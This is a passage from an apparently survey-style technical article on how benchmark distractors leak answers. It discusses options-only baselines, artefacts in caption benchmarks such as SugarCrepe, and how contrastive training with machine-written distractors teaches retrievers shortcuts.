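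Cluster cues, like any rule that ignores the query, are less useful when all queries share one corpus. A model may find the centre of every dense group, but it needs the query to choose among them. Each distractor may also have as many close neighbours in the corpus as the correct item does, so the correct item no longer stands out.

The cue can still work with topic matching. A retriever could use the query's topic to find the right group, and a listwise reranker could then pick the central candidate. If every distractor is a single edit, as in the Eiffel Tower example, this system would be right every time using only the query's topic.

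Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tried a similar kind of sharing in multiple-choice tests. They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage and asked models to match each question with its answer. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, five questions with four options each gave a list of 20. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. On QuALITY, accuracy fell from 95.5 to 92.3 percent for the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 70.4 to 46.7 percent for the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B.

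The drop in accuracy came from having more plausible wrong answers in the list, not from the list's length. When Eltahir and colleagues kept the longer lists but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, every text model scored at least as well on QuALITY as in the original format. This doesn't isolate cluster cues, because the models saw the questions and may have been ruling out weak options one at a time. Pooling didn't make the models depend more on the passage, since removing the passage lowered their accuracy by 56 percent in the original format and 49 percent with the pooled options.

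### Answering from the options alone

The answer choices in a multiple-choice question form a small candidate pool, so a language model shown only the choices serves as a query-blind baseline. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models this way on three benchmarks. The models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models, and all scored well above chance.

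Training raises the scores further. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question. It reached 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 23 percent without this training. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested a bank of exam questions for Ukrainian judges, after removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options.

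| Test | Model, without the question | Chance | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | LLaMA-2 70B | 25% | 58.5% | Balepur and colleagues, 2024 |
| ARC (school science) | GPT-5 | about 25% | 55.7% | Balepur and colleagues, 2025 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 25% | 39% | Chandak and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 41% | Chandak and colleagues |
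| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 51% | Chandak and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Qwen3-4B, trained | 50% | 83% | Chandak and colleagues |
| Ukrainian judges' exam, filtered | GPT-5.6 | 25% | 51.5% | Ovcharov |

These scores show that the options carry information about the answer, but cluster cues are only one possible source. The two-option version of TruthfulQA has no such cues, because neither of two candidates can be more central or the odd one out. The trained model was still right 83 percent of the time, so it must have used properties of the individual options, such as unnatural wording. *Judging by the Cover* describes a filter that had to discard 314 of the 790 pairs in this version to bring the accuracy of a classifier based on surface features close to chance.

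In a 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues tried to separate the two sources by showing models all four options together and also showing each option alone and asking whether it was correct. In the second test, a model that accepted two options, including the right one, earned 0.5, the expected score from guessing between them. It earned 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they were comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with one option at a time.

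This is the most direct evidence that language models use relations among candidates, but the method may underestimate how much a model can get from individual options. A yes/no answer doesn't record the model's confidence, so a model that slightly prefers the right option might accept all four and score no better than chance.

Ovcharov also attributes most of the effect on the judges' exam to individual options. In one question, the correct option refers to "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the Ukrainian civil code, while a distractor has "various everyday transactions", which is not legal language. A model that knows the code can recognise the real phrase without the question. On another law exam, where the options only pointed to statements in the question (such as "i and iii"), models scored at chance.

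Ovcharov's results also show why options-only scores should be checked for position bias. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent on the filtered exam, apparently above chance. But it chose option A 92 percent of the time, and A was the right answer slightly more often than the other letters. After a correction for each model's bias toward particular letters, only four of 18 models kept a sizeable advantage: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

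### Guessing the odd one out or inferring the question

A model may also work out the missing question from the options and answer that. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't break down, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. Balepur and colleagues consider the first route a harmful shortcut and the second less of a problem, because the model has in effect answered the original question.

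BenchMarker, a tool for auditing benchmarks, tries to distinguish shortcuts from answers reached by inferring the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each choose an answer from the options alone and write down what they think the question was. A language model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The tool takes a majority vote of the three models and flags a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On 271 questions that people had also checked, the best judge agreed with them 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a rule that never flagged anything.

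The distinction matters on the original TruthfulQA, where the models could answer 83 percent of questions from the options alone but BenchMarker flagged only 6 percent as shortcuts. It flagged 12 percent of MMLU and 31 percent of HellaSwag. Removing the flagged questions from all 12 benchmarks in the audit did not change the ranking of ten models. When the models could read the question, they were no more accurate on flagged questions than on the others, averaging 73 percent on the flagged ones and 77 percent on the rest across the benchmarks. However, the flagged questions may have been harder in other ways.

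Models' written reasoning offers some support for the idea that they infer the question. Balepur and colleagues (2025) read 180 explanations that three models gave for their options-only answers on ARC. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time if it chose the right answer and 9 percent of the time if it chose a wrong one. The researchers treat these explanations as soft evidence, since a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

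They also found clear cases of the odd-one-out rule. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

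A model that guesses the question correctly may still have used a cluster cue. It could pick the odd one out first and then write a question to fit it, which is especially easy when the options repeat the question's wording, as "The Eiffel Tower opened to visitors in May 1889" does for a question about when the tower opened. The 6 percent figure for TruthfulQA is therefore better read as a minimum for how often the options alone reveal the answer.

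The distinction also matters less for a retrieval benchmark. Suppose a model reads ten near-copies of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, works out that the query must be about the tower's opening date, and uses memory to pick the copy with the correct date. This takes real knowledge, but the model has not matched anything to the query. If the benchmark is meant to test that matching, inferring the query is also a shortcut.

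Cluster cues in retrieval pools follow from the geometry, but no published experiment appears to have tested for them by ranking a benchmark's candidates by centrality, or by how far each is from the rest, and comparing the result with chance. The multiple-choice results make such cues plausible for models that read a whole list, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a pool of 100 documents or molecules.

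## How can the way distractors were made give them away?

A construction artefact can be visible in a single candidate, whereas a model has to compare candidates to use a cluster cue. If the correct items come from one source and the distractors from another, each candidate contains some evidence of where it came from. A model that scores candidates one at a time can use this evidence without reading the query.

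### Ranking candidates by their source

Let P₊(c) be the probability that the builder's procedure produces candidate c as a correct item, and P₋(c) the probability that it produces c as a distractor. Suppose the candidates are independent and exactly one is correct. If candidate i is correct, the probability of the whole pool is P₊(cᵢ) times the P₋ of every other candidate. Dividing this by the product of P₋ over all candidates, which is the same whichever one is correct, gives the likelihood ratio P₊(cᵢ)/P₋(cᵢ). No rule that ignores the query can do better than ranking by this ratio. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1 and ranking by it is no better than chance. If they differ at all, it does better than chance.

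Suppose 40 percent of distractors and 2 percent of correct items contain a grammatical error. With two candidates, a rule that picks the one without an error and guesses on ties chooses correctly 69 percent of the time. With ten candidates, it chooses correctly only 16 percent of the time, because about five of the nine distractors usually have no errors either.

Now suppose instead that 40 percent of correct items have the mark and 2 percent of distractors do. Two-way accuracy is again 69 percent, but accuracy in a pool of ten is 42 percent. A mark that is rare among distractors still helps considerably in a large pool, and the unusual string formats of correct molecules in MassSpecGym are a mark of this kind.

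Making distractors by editing the correct item can strengthen an artefact, because the distractors then depend on that item. If a benchmark builder makes each distractor by adding a phrase to the correct caption, the correct caption is always the shorter of the two, even when both are of ordinary length.

Relevant passages and distractors can also differ when nobody has altered either for the benchmark. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. In MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and passages, the passages labelled relevant had lower perplexity than the others, as they did in every other dataset where the comparison was possible. The paper's explanation is that correct passages often come from edited, polished sources, while the rest are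 more mixed.

### Captions written by rule

The best-documented artefacts are in benchmarks that test whether image–text models recognise how the parts of a scene fit together. The query is an image, and the distractors are altered versions of its caption. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined three of these benchmarks (CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList). Simple programs had generated the distractors by replacing a word, swapping two words, shuffling the sentence or inserting "no" or "not", without checking whether the result made sense. "Olives and grapes on a plate" became "olives and grapes inside a plate", and other distractors included "the grass is eating the horse" and "there is a words".

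Hsieh and colleagues gave only the captions to two text models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each model's answer was the caption it scored highest. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with the best result from 17 versions of CLIP, which also received the images.

| Task | Chance | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced words | 16.7 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
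| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7 | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7 | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| ARO, relations | 50 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 20 | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, shuffled Flickr captions | 20 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
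| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

Vera beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks. The grammar model beat Vera only on the shuffled captions, where the distractors were barely sentences.

Some of these wins reflect CLIP's weakness as much as the artefact. On ARO's relations, the best CLIP model scored only four points above guessing, so a blind model needed little information to beat it. Such a low score also means that CLIP was hardly using the artefact. The results show that a model could pass these tests without using the image, but not that CLIP did so.

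### Balancing the scores

SugarCrepe is the replacement that Hsieh and colleagues built, using photographs and captions from the COCO collection. They made its distractors in three stages.

First, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each caption by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation, and told it to keep the sentence fluent and sensible. They left out shuffling, which almost never gives a plausible sentence, and negation, because the word "not" would give the distractor away.

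People then compared the new captions with the images and removed false negatives. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" may leave the caption true.

The third stage balanced the scores of the two text models. For each pair of captions, the researchers subtracted the distractor's score from the correct caption's score, once for Vera and once for the grammar model. They used these two gaps, each between −1 and 1, as coordinates to place the pair on a 100 by 100 grid. The algorithm then kept equal numbers of pairs from each cell and its mirror image on the opposite side of the centre. If the cell around (0.03, −0.05) held 40 pairs and the cell around (−0.03, 0.05) held 25, the algorithm would keep a random 25 of the 40 and all 25 from the other cell.

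After this step, each model scores the distractor higher as often as it scores the correct caption higher. Combining the two models' gaps doesn't help identify the correct caption either. If a blind rule is given the two captions in random order, any combination of gaps is as likely when the first caption is correct as when the second is, apart from small differences within a cell. Balancing each model separately would not guarantee this.

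The final benchmark has 7,512 pairs in seven categories. The grammar model scored 50.0 percent in every category, and Vera scored between 49.2 and 49.6. The CLIP models ranged from near-human accuracy on replaced objects to no more than 75 percent on either kind of swap, where people scored 99 or 100.

### What the balancing missed

Balancing removes only the cues that its two text models can detect. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that other artefacts might remain, and further tests soon found some. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave BLIP, a captioning model, images of random noise and selected the caption to which it assigned a higher probability. This caption was correct for 75.9 percent of replacements, 77.1 percent of swaps and 70.9 percent of additions. CLIP, given the real images, scored 80.8, 63.3 and 75.1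 percent.

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a caption model on text alone and then fine-tuned it on COCO captions. It never saw an image, but it beat CLIP in five of SugarCrepe's seven categories:

| Edit | CLIP, with the image | Text-only caption model |
|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 99.2% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 98.1% |
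| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 78.8% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 82.3% |

Distractors can be recognizable partly because ChatGPT wrote them, while COCO's annotators wrote the correct captions. A model that has learned the annotators' style is estimating P₊(c), the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the average score from 78.8 to 82.3 percent.

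Length is another cue. Adding an object makes a caption longer but not necessarily less plausible or grammatical, so the balancing would not necessarily remove this cue. Udandarao and colleagues scored each caption by its total log-probability under the language model LLaMA-2 13B, which usually falls with every extra word. This score picked the correct caption for 92.0 percent of added objects.

Dividing by the number of tokens lowered accuracy to 16.3 percent. In a two-way test, reversing the rule would raise that to 83.7 percent, so a blind score far below chance is as much a sign of an artefact as one far above it.

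Adding more filters of the same kind may not solve the problem. Udandarao and colleagues tested two models with the same base network as the grammar model but trained on other language tasks. On distractors made by adding an object, these models scored 88.5 and 96.6 percent, while the grammar model scored 46.2 percent.

A fixed model also misses patterns that it could learn with training. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) split a benchmark's questions about images or videos into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. Before training, the model scored 24.2 percent on MMStar and 25.5 percent on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to guessing. Training raised the scores to 29.5 and 39.1 percent, so the text-only model learned much more from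 the VSI-Bench questions. A classifier trained this way on SugarCrepe's own pairs might well score above the text-only caption model's 82 percent.

CLIP's scores on SugarCrepe probably don't depend heavily on these artefacts. CLIP did best on replaced objects, where the text-only model was weakest, and did poorly on added attributes, where the text-only model was almost perfect.

The concern is greater for models that score a caption t by its probability given the image i. By Bayes' rule, P(t | i) is proportional to P(i | t)P(t), so the score includes P(t), the caption's probability without any image. Lin and colleagues divided the score by P(t)^α, which removes more of this prior as α rises from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On ARO's shuffled Flickr captions, removing all of it cut BLIP's accuracy from 99.5 to 44.5 percent.

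On SugarCrepe, removing part of the prior P(t) from BLIP's score raised accuracy, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark's distractors are more realistic. But removing all of it lowered accuracy from 93.3 to 83.2 percent on replacements, from 91.0 to 85.5 on swaps and from 91.0 to 85.9 on additions. If the prior held no information about the answer, removing it should not have lowered accuracy, so the drop suggests that BLIP's score was benefiting from a leftover artefact. Errors in estimating P(t) could also explain some of the drop.

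### Did training on hard distractors teach composition?

Before SugarCrepe, researchers had reported large gains from training CLIP with edited captions as extra distractors, a method known as NegCLIP. Hsieh and colleagues checked whether those gains would survive on better distractors. They recreated the old rule-written edits on COCO captions, so that the correct captions came from the same source in both tests, and turned every test into a choice between two captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without each type of edit:

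| Edits in training | Test on the same rule-written edits, without → with | SugarCrepe test | Accuracy on SugarCrepe, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 77.1% → 94.5% | Replace | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swap | 68.8% → 94.5% | Swap | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Negate | 61.2% → 99.5% | Add | 85.6% → 85.8% |

Having less room to improve does not fully explain the smaller gains on SugarCrepe. On swaps, starting scores on the two tests were similar, but training removed 82 percent of the errors on the rule-written test and only 18 percent on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise artefacts, and that earlier benchmarks had greatly overstated the models' progress.

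This explanation fits the results, but the comparison does not rule out others. ChatGPT's edits differ from the programs' edits in content as well as fluency, so some of the gain may have been lost because the kinds of change were unfamiliar. The remaining gains on SugarCrepe are also uncertain, since that test has artefacts of its own.

A more direct check is to edit a caption without making it wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues did this for more than 50,000 images in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024). For the caption "cutting board next to pan", the existing distractor was "cutting board far from pan", and they added the correct alternative "cutting board near pan". A model that responds to the meaning of the edit should lower its score for "far from" but not for "near".

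Kamath and colleagues' results for DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP whose training included captions with replaced words, look more like edit detection. Its average matching score was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for wrong ones and 0.131 for harmless rewordings. Ordinary CLIP's scores, in the same order, were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. Training had taught DAC-LLM to lower its score for edited captions, but it lowered scores for harmless rewordings at least as much. Kamath and colleagues point out that every edit in this kind of training makes the caption wrong, so a model can satisfy the training objective just by detecting that a caption was edited.

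When a model had to rank both correct captions above the wrong one, DAC-LLM's accuracy on replacements fell from 87.6 to 48.9 percent, and CLIP's fell from 61.6 to 46.8 percent. Some of the drop comes from the extra condition, which lowers chance accuracy from 50 to 33.3 percent, but DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP also shrank from 26 percentage points to 2.1.

The evidence against NegCLIP itself is weaker. Kamath and colleagues counted how often a model ranked the wrong caption between the two correct ones. On swaps, this happened for 26.4 percent of images with NegCLIP and 21.7 percent with CLIP. On replacements, it happened slightly less often with NegCLIP (21.5 percent) than with CLIP (23.2 percent).

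SugarCrepe++, a later version of the benchmark, also requires a model to rank two correct captions above each distractor. Researchers still use the original, but *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) advises interpreting the original's results cautiously, because they don't establish that a model understands meaning rather than wording.

### Separating the edit from the error in text

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports that machine-made distractors also introduce "source-dependent shortcuts" in text retrieval. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied the related task of judging whether a set of passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. Each candidate in this task is a whole set of passages, so a benchmark needs incomplete sets as distractors.

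Deleting a passage leaves an obvious trace. MuSiQue is a collection of questions that each need several passages. When one passage was missing, a classifier using only features such as length and word overlap with the question ranked the complete set above the incomplete one in 92 percent of pairs. Han and colleagues therefore changed a name instead of deleting a passage, which cut the figure to 57 percent.

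An invented example shows their design. The question is "Which country does the director of *Lost Harbour* come from?", and the relevant passages come in three versions:

| Version | First passage | Second passage | Evidence | Edited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anna Berg directed *Lost Harbour*. | Anna Berg comes from Norway. | Complete | No |
| B | Clara Holt directed *Lost Harbour*. | Clara Holt comes from Norway. | Complete | Yes |
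| D | Anna Berg directed *Lost Harbour*. | Clara Holt comes from Norway. | Broken | Yes |

An ordinary benchmark measures how often version A, which is unedited and has complete evidence, outscores version D, which is edited and has broken evidence. A high score could come from either difference. Version B separates the two because it is edited but still has complete evidence. The chain effect is the share of pairs in which B outscores D, minus 0.5. The edit effect is the share in which A outscores B, minus 0.5. A fourth version, C, would be unedited and have broken evidence, but it can't be made because breaking the evidence requires an edit.

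All the systems below use the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The probe is a small classifier trained on the activity of one layer, the fine-tuned judge has extra trained weights, and the untrained judge answers yes or no.

| Questions | System | A outscores D | Chain effect | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, 324 pairs | Probe | 0.968 | −0.025 | +0.438 |
| | Fine-tuned judge | 0.994 | +0.395 | +0.438 |
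| | Untrained judge | 0.889 | +0.312 | +0.102 |
| HotpotQA, 2,276 pairs | Probe | 0.995 | +0.192 | +0.432 |
| | Fine-tuned judge | 0.998 | +0.456 | +0.474 |
| | Untrained judge | 0.969 | +0.321 | +0.303 |

On MuSiQue, the probe had an almost perfect ordinary score but could not tell complete evidence from broken evidence when both contained edits. The untrained judge had the lowest ordinary score and was the only system that clearly responded more to the evidence than to the edit.

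That contrast did not fully hold on HotpotQA, another collection of questions that need several passages. Han and colleagues had set two criteria in advance: every trained system should respond more to the edit, and the untrained judge should respond more to the evidence. Five of the six trained systems responded more to the edit. The untrained judge's chain effect exceeded its edit effect by only 0.018, with a 95 percent interval from −0.007 to 0.042, so it did not meet the second criterion.

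The comparison between B and D is also uneven, because B has two edited passages and D has one. A system that counted edits would score B lower and appear less sensitive to the evidence than it was. Han and colleagues tested this on another 122 MuSiQue pairs by adding an edit to D's first passage. The probe's chain effect rose from −0.205 to +0.180, so the imbalance may have hidden some sensitivity.

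A further test used two replacement names. If the second name in the example is Dana Cole, the two passages can name Holt and Holt, Cole and Cole, Holt and Cole, or Cole and Holt. The first two sets are complete and the last two are broken, and each edited passage appears once in a complete set and once in a broken one. A rule that scores passages separately and adds the scores therefore has no advantage, however well it detects edits. The measure is again a win rate minus 0.5, so its maximum is 0.5.

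Han and colleagues ran this test on 2,214 of the HotpotQA pairs, which they have not released. They included a baseline that used Llama-3.1-8B to measure the probability of each passage separately, without checking whether the passages fit together. On the ordinary comparison of A with D, this baseline scored 0.997, almost level with the best of the 11 systems they evaluated. On the crossed test it scored exactly 0, while the 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484.

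The systems were therefore responding to something about how the passages fit together. But a rule that only checked whether the linking name in the first passage matched the title of the second scored the full 0.500 without using the question. Han and colleagues therefore treat a high score on the crossed test as evidence that a system detects mismatched names, not that it reasons across passages. All 11 systems also responded to the editing itself, since a second edit lowered their scores further even when the evidence was already broken.

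## When does a model learn the shortcut from its training distractors?

A high score from a blind model, or from a simple rule like EdgeBank, proves that a candidate pool contains a cue, but not that other models use it. Whether a model uses the cue depends largely on its training. If the cue also separated correct items from distractors in the training data, training would have encouraged the model to use it. This is the concern about NegCLIP, which was trained with edited captions as distractors.

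### Why the loss rewards any difference

Contrastive training works by minimising a loss. For a query whose correct item scores s₊ and whose N training distractors score s₁ to s_N, the loss is

L = −log( e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + ... + e^(s_N/τ)) )

The temperature τ sets how much a given difference in scores matters. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct item. The loss depends only on the scores, so it rewards scoring the correct item above the distractors whether or not the difference depends on the query.

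Suppose a query has 15 distractors, all carrying a mark that the correct item lacks, and the model at first scores all 16 candidates equally. It gives the correct item a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 2.77. If τ is 0.05 and the model learns to subtract 0.25 from the score of any marked item, the correct item's probability rises to 91 percent and the loss falls to 0.10, even though the model has learned nothing about the query.

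The loss pushes each distractor's score down in proportion to the probability the model gives that distractor. That probability has fallen from 6.25 percent to 0.6 percent, so a mark that is easy to detect can remove most of the pressure to learn content.

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates this with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture among versions of other pictures. When the researchers added a random patch to the corner of each picture as a watermark, the loss quickly levelled off and the network performed substantially worse. The network has to match one watermark to another to take this shortcut, so it uses the query but not what the picture shows.

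More data or a larger model would not solve the problem. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* includes a proof that the score with the lowest possible expected loss is

s(q, d) = log( p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q) ) + C(q)

Here p₊ is the probability that document d is the correct item for query q, p₋ is the probability that the training procedure picks d as a distractor, and C(q) is the same for every candidate. (The temperature is left out, since it only rescales the score.) This is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, with the query added. If m is the document's content and a is an artefact such as polished prose, the ratio splits into two terms:

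log( p₊(m | q) / p₋(m | q) ) + log( p₊(a | q, m) / p₋(a | q, m) )

The second term disappears only if the artefact is equally common among correct items and distractors with the same content. If 60 percent of correct items are polished, compared with 20 percent of distractors with the same content, the ideal score adds log 3 (1.10) for polished prose and log 0.5 (−0.69) for unpolished prose. A polished passage therefore scores 1.79 higher than an unpolished one with identical content.

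### Training on machine-written distractors

A shortcut learned in training is useless when the test pool lacks the artefact it depends on, and a model that relied on it may have learned little else. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* reports an extreme case. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to retrieve documents, using about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. BM25 mined 15 distractors for each query, and a larger language model wrote others after reading the query and the correct document.

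The table shows NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is higher when a model places correct items nearer the top of its first ten results. The researchers generated the "revised" distractors with their own method.

| Training distractors | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 | 62.81 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 | 64.65 |
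| Up to 15 generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| Up to 15 generated, revised | 34.58 | 11.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 11.45 |
| 15 mined, 3 generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 | 63.05 |
| 15 mined, 3 generated, revised, with a regulariser | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 | 66.55 |

A model trained only on generated distractors could retrieve almost nothing, although even training on random distractors gave an average score of 62.81. A model that had learned only to tell machine-written text from real documents would fail this way, because every document in the test collections was real.

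The researchers looked for the cue by embedding the texts for 2,000 queries with a separate, already trained encoder and clustering the vectors. About 24 percent of the generated distractors fell into clusters that contained no queries, correct documents or mined distractors. Of these, 88.8 percent were generic background text, compared with 63.8 percent of the other generated distractors.

Those clusters show that the cue existed. To see whether the model used it, the researchers tracked how much each kind of distractor contributed to the loss. Early in training, a generated distractor had 1.34 times the weight of a mined one. By the last checkpoint, this ratio had fallen below 0.005, so the model had learned to reject generated text almost completely. But vague or off-topic text is also easy to reject based on its content, so this result alone doesn't establish that the model was detecting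 style.

The paper expresses the shortcut as mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z is a distractor's source (mined or generated) and s is its similarity to the query, then

I(Z; s) = H(Z) − H(Z | s)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the source before seeing the similarity, and H(Z | s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 15 mined distractors and three generated ones, H(Z) is 0.65 bits. The mutual information would be the full 0.65 bits if every generated distractor scored below every mined one, since the similarity would then determine the source, and zero if the two kinds had the same distribution of scores.

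The paper counts any mutual information above zero as shortcut learning, which is too broad. If the generated distractors were closer to the query in content, even a perfect model would score the two kinds of distractor differently. The artefact term in the ideal score is a better test because it compares documents with the same content.

The researchers made two changes to reduce the separation. First, the language model lists what a document must contain to answer the query, then writes distractors that each fail one requirement. For the Eiffel Tower question, a distractor might give the date when construction began instead of the opening date. Second, the model is shown mined documents and tries to rewrite one of them while keeping its style. With both changes, the share of generated distractors in clusters of their own fell from 24 to 3 percent.

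The second change is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss. One part rewards high entropy in the weights of a query's generated distractors. The other penalises the model if their combined weight differs from their share of the pool, here 3 out of 18. For any one query, the entropy is highest when the generated distractors are all equally similar to it, although the paper describes the first part as spreading them over a range of similarities. The second part keeps the generated distractors roughly level with the mined ones.

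On TriviaQA, the researchers also tested each change separately. Adding three ordinary generated distractors to the mined ones had lowered NDCG@10 from 56.75 to 53.16. The revised distractors raised it to 57.61 without the regulariser, the regulariser raised it to 57.11 with the ordinary distractors, and both changes together raised it to 59.02. The 57.11 result is the best evidence that separability caused the harm, because only the loss had changed.

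All of these results come from one small model, and generated distractors don't always cause a collapse. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025), retrievers trained on generated distractors still learned to retrieve, but performed worse than those trained on distractors mined by BM25 or a cross-encoder. Combining generated and mined distractors helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Retrievers that prefer machine-written text

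A learned artefact can also affect how a model ranks equally relevant documents. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* tested this on 14 datasets that pair each human-written passage with a machine-written version of the same content. It subtracts the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model tends to rank machine-written text higher.

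Five retrievers trained on relevance labels had average preferences between −0.099 and −0.115, where negative values mean a preference for machine-written text. Three others trained without such labels showed no common pattern, so the researchers fine-tuned them on MS MARCO. Their averages over the 14 datasets then shifted toward machine-written text, from +0.02 to −0.07 for Contriever, −0.02 to −0.11 for E5, and +0.17 to −0.09 for SimCSE. On HotpotQA, however, Contriever's strong preference for machine-written text almost disappeared after fine-tuning, going from −0.273 to −0.004.

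As the previous section showed, MS MARCO's correct passages are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text is also more predictable, so a retriever that learned to favour the style of correct passages would favour machine-written ones too. Predictability itself can explain only a little of this preference. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, had a correlation of between −0.021 and −0.033 with the five retrievers' scores, accounting for at most about 0.1 percent of the variation. Other differences in style probably matter more.

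To test the explanation, the researchers trained retrievers that differed only in their distractors:

| Training distractors | Preference | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passages of other queries in the batch | −0.023 | 47.5 |
| The same, plus one mined passage | −0.097 | 49.3 |
| One mined passage | −0.109 | 48.7 |
| One passage mined from those relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 47.8 |

Two explanations fit the first three rows. Mined passages are harder to distinguish from the correct one, and they also come from the whole collection, where most passages answer no training query. In the last row, BM25 still searched for a passage that shared words with the query, but only among passages that were correct for other queries. If mining itself caused the preference, the preference should have stayed near −0.109, but it returned to −0.023, which suggests that the cause is the pool from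 which the distractors came.

The proof predicts this result. When every distractor is the correct answer to some other query, correct items and distractors have much the same style, so the artefact term is close to zero.

The control doesn't keep everything else equal. The distractors may have been easier, because a smaller pool probably contains fewer close matches. Passages already labelled for another query may also be less likely to be false negatives. The other mined passages came from a ready-made MS MARCO file instead of a new BM25 search. The researchers acknowledge that changing the distractors can change their difficulty, topical overlap and rate of false negatives. Some preference remained on individual datasets (−0.158 on TREC-COVID, for example).

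In a separate test on retrievers that were already trained, the researchers averaged the difference between the vectors of machine-written passages and their human-written versions, then removed that direction from every passage vector. ANCE's average preference shrank from −0.106 to −0.014, and DRAGON's from −0.099 to −0.067. This shows that the retrievers' scores depended on the direction, but it doesn't show where they learned it. The direction also partly matched the average difference between correct passages and mined distractors on MS MARCO, which links it to training.

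### What blind training can find

Blind training can reveal cues that an untrained model misses, as the text-only model's gains on VSI-Bench showed. In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) tested for such cues while building a set of multiple-choice questions about surgical videos. The query is a video clip with a question, and the candidates are written answers. They gave the released Qwen3-VL-8B model the question and answers without the video, then trained it on other questions in the same blind format and tested it again.

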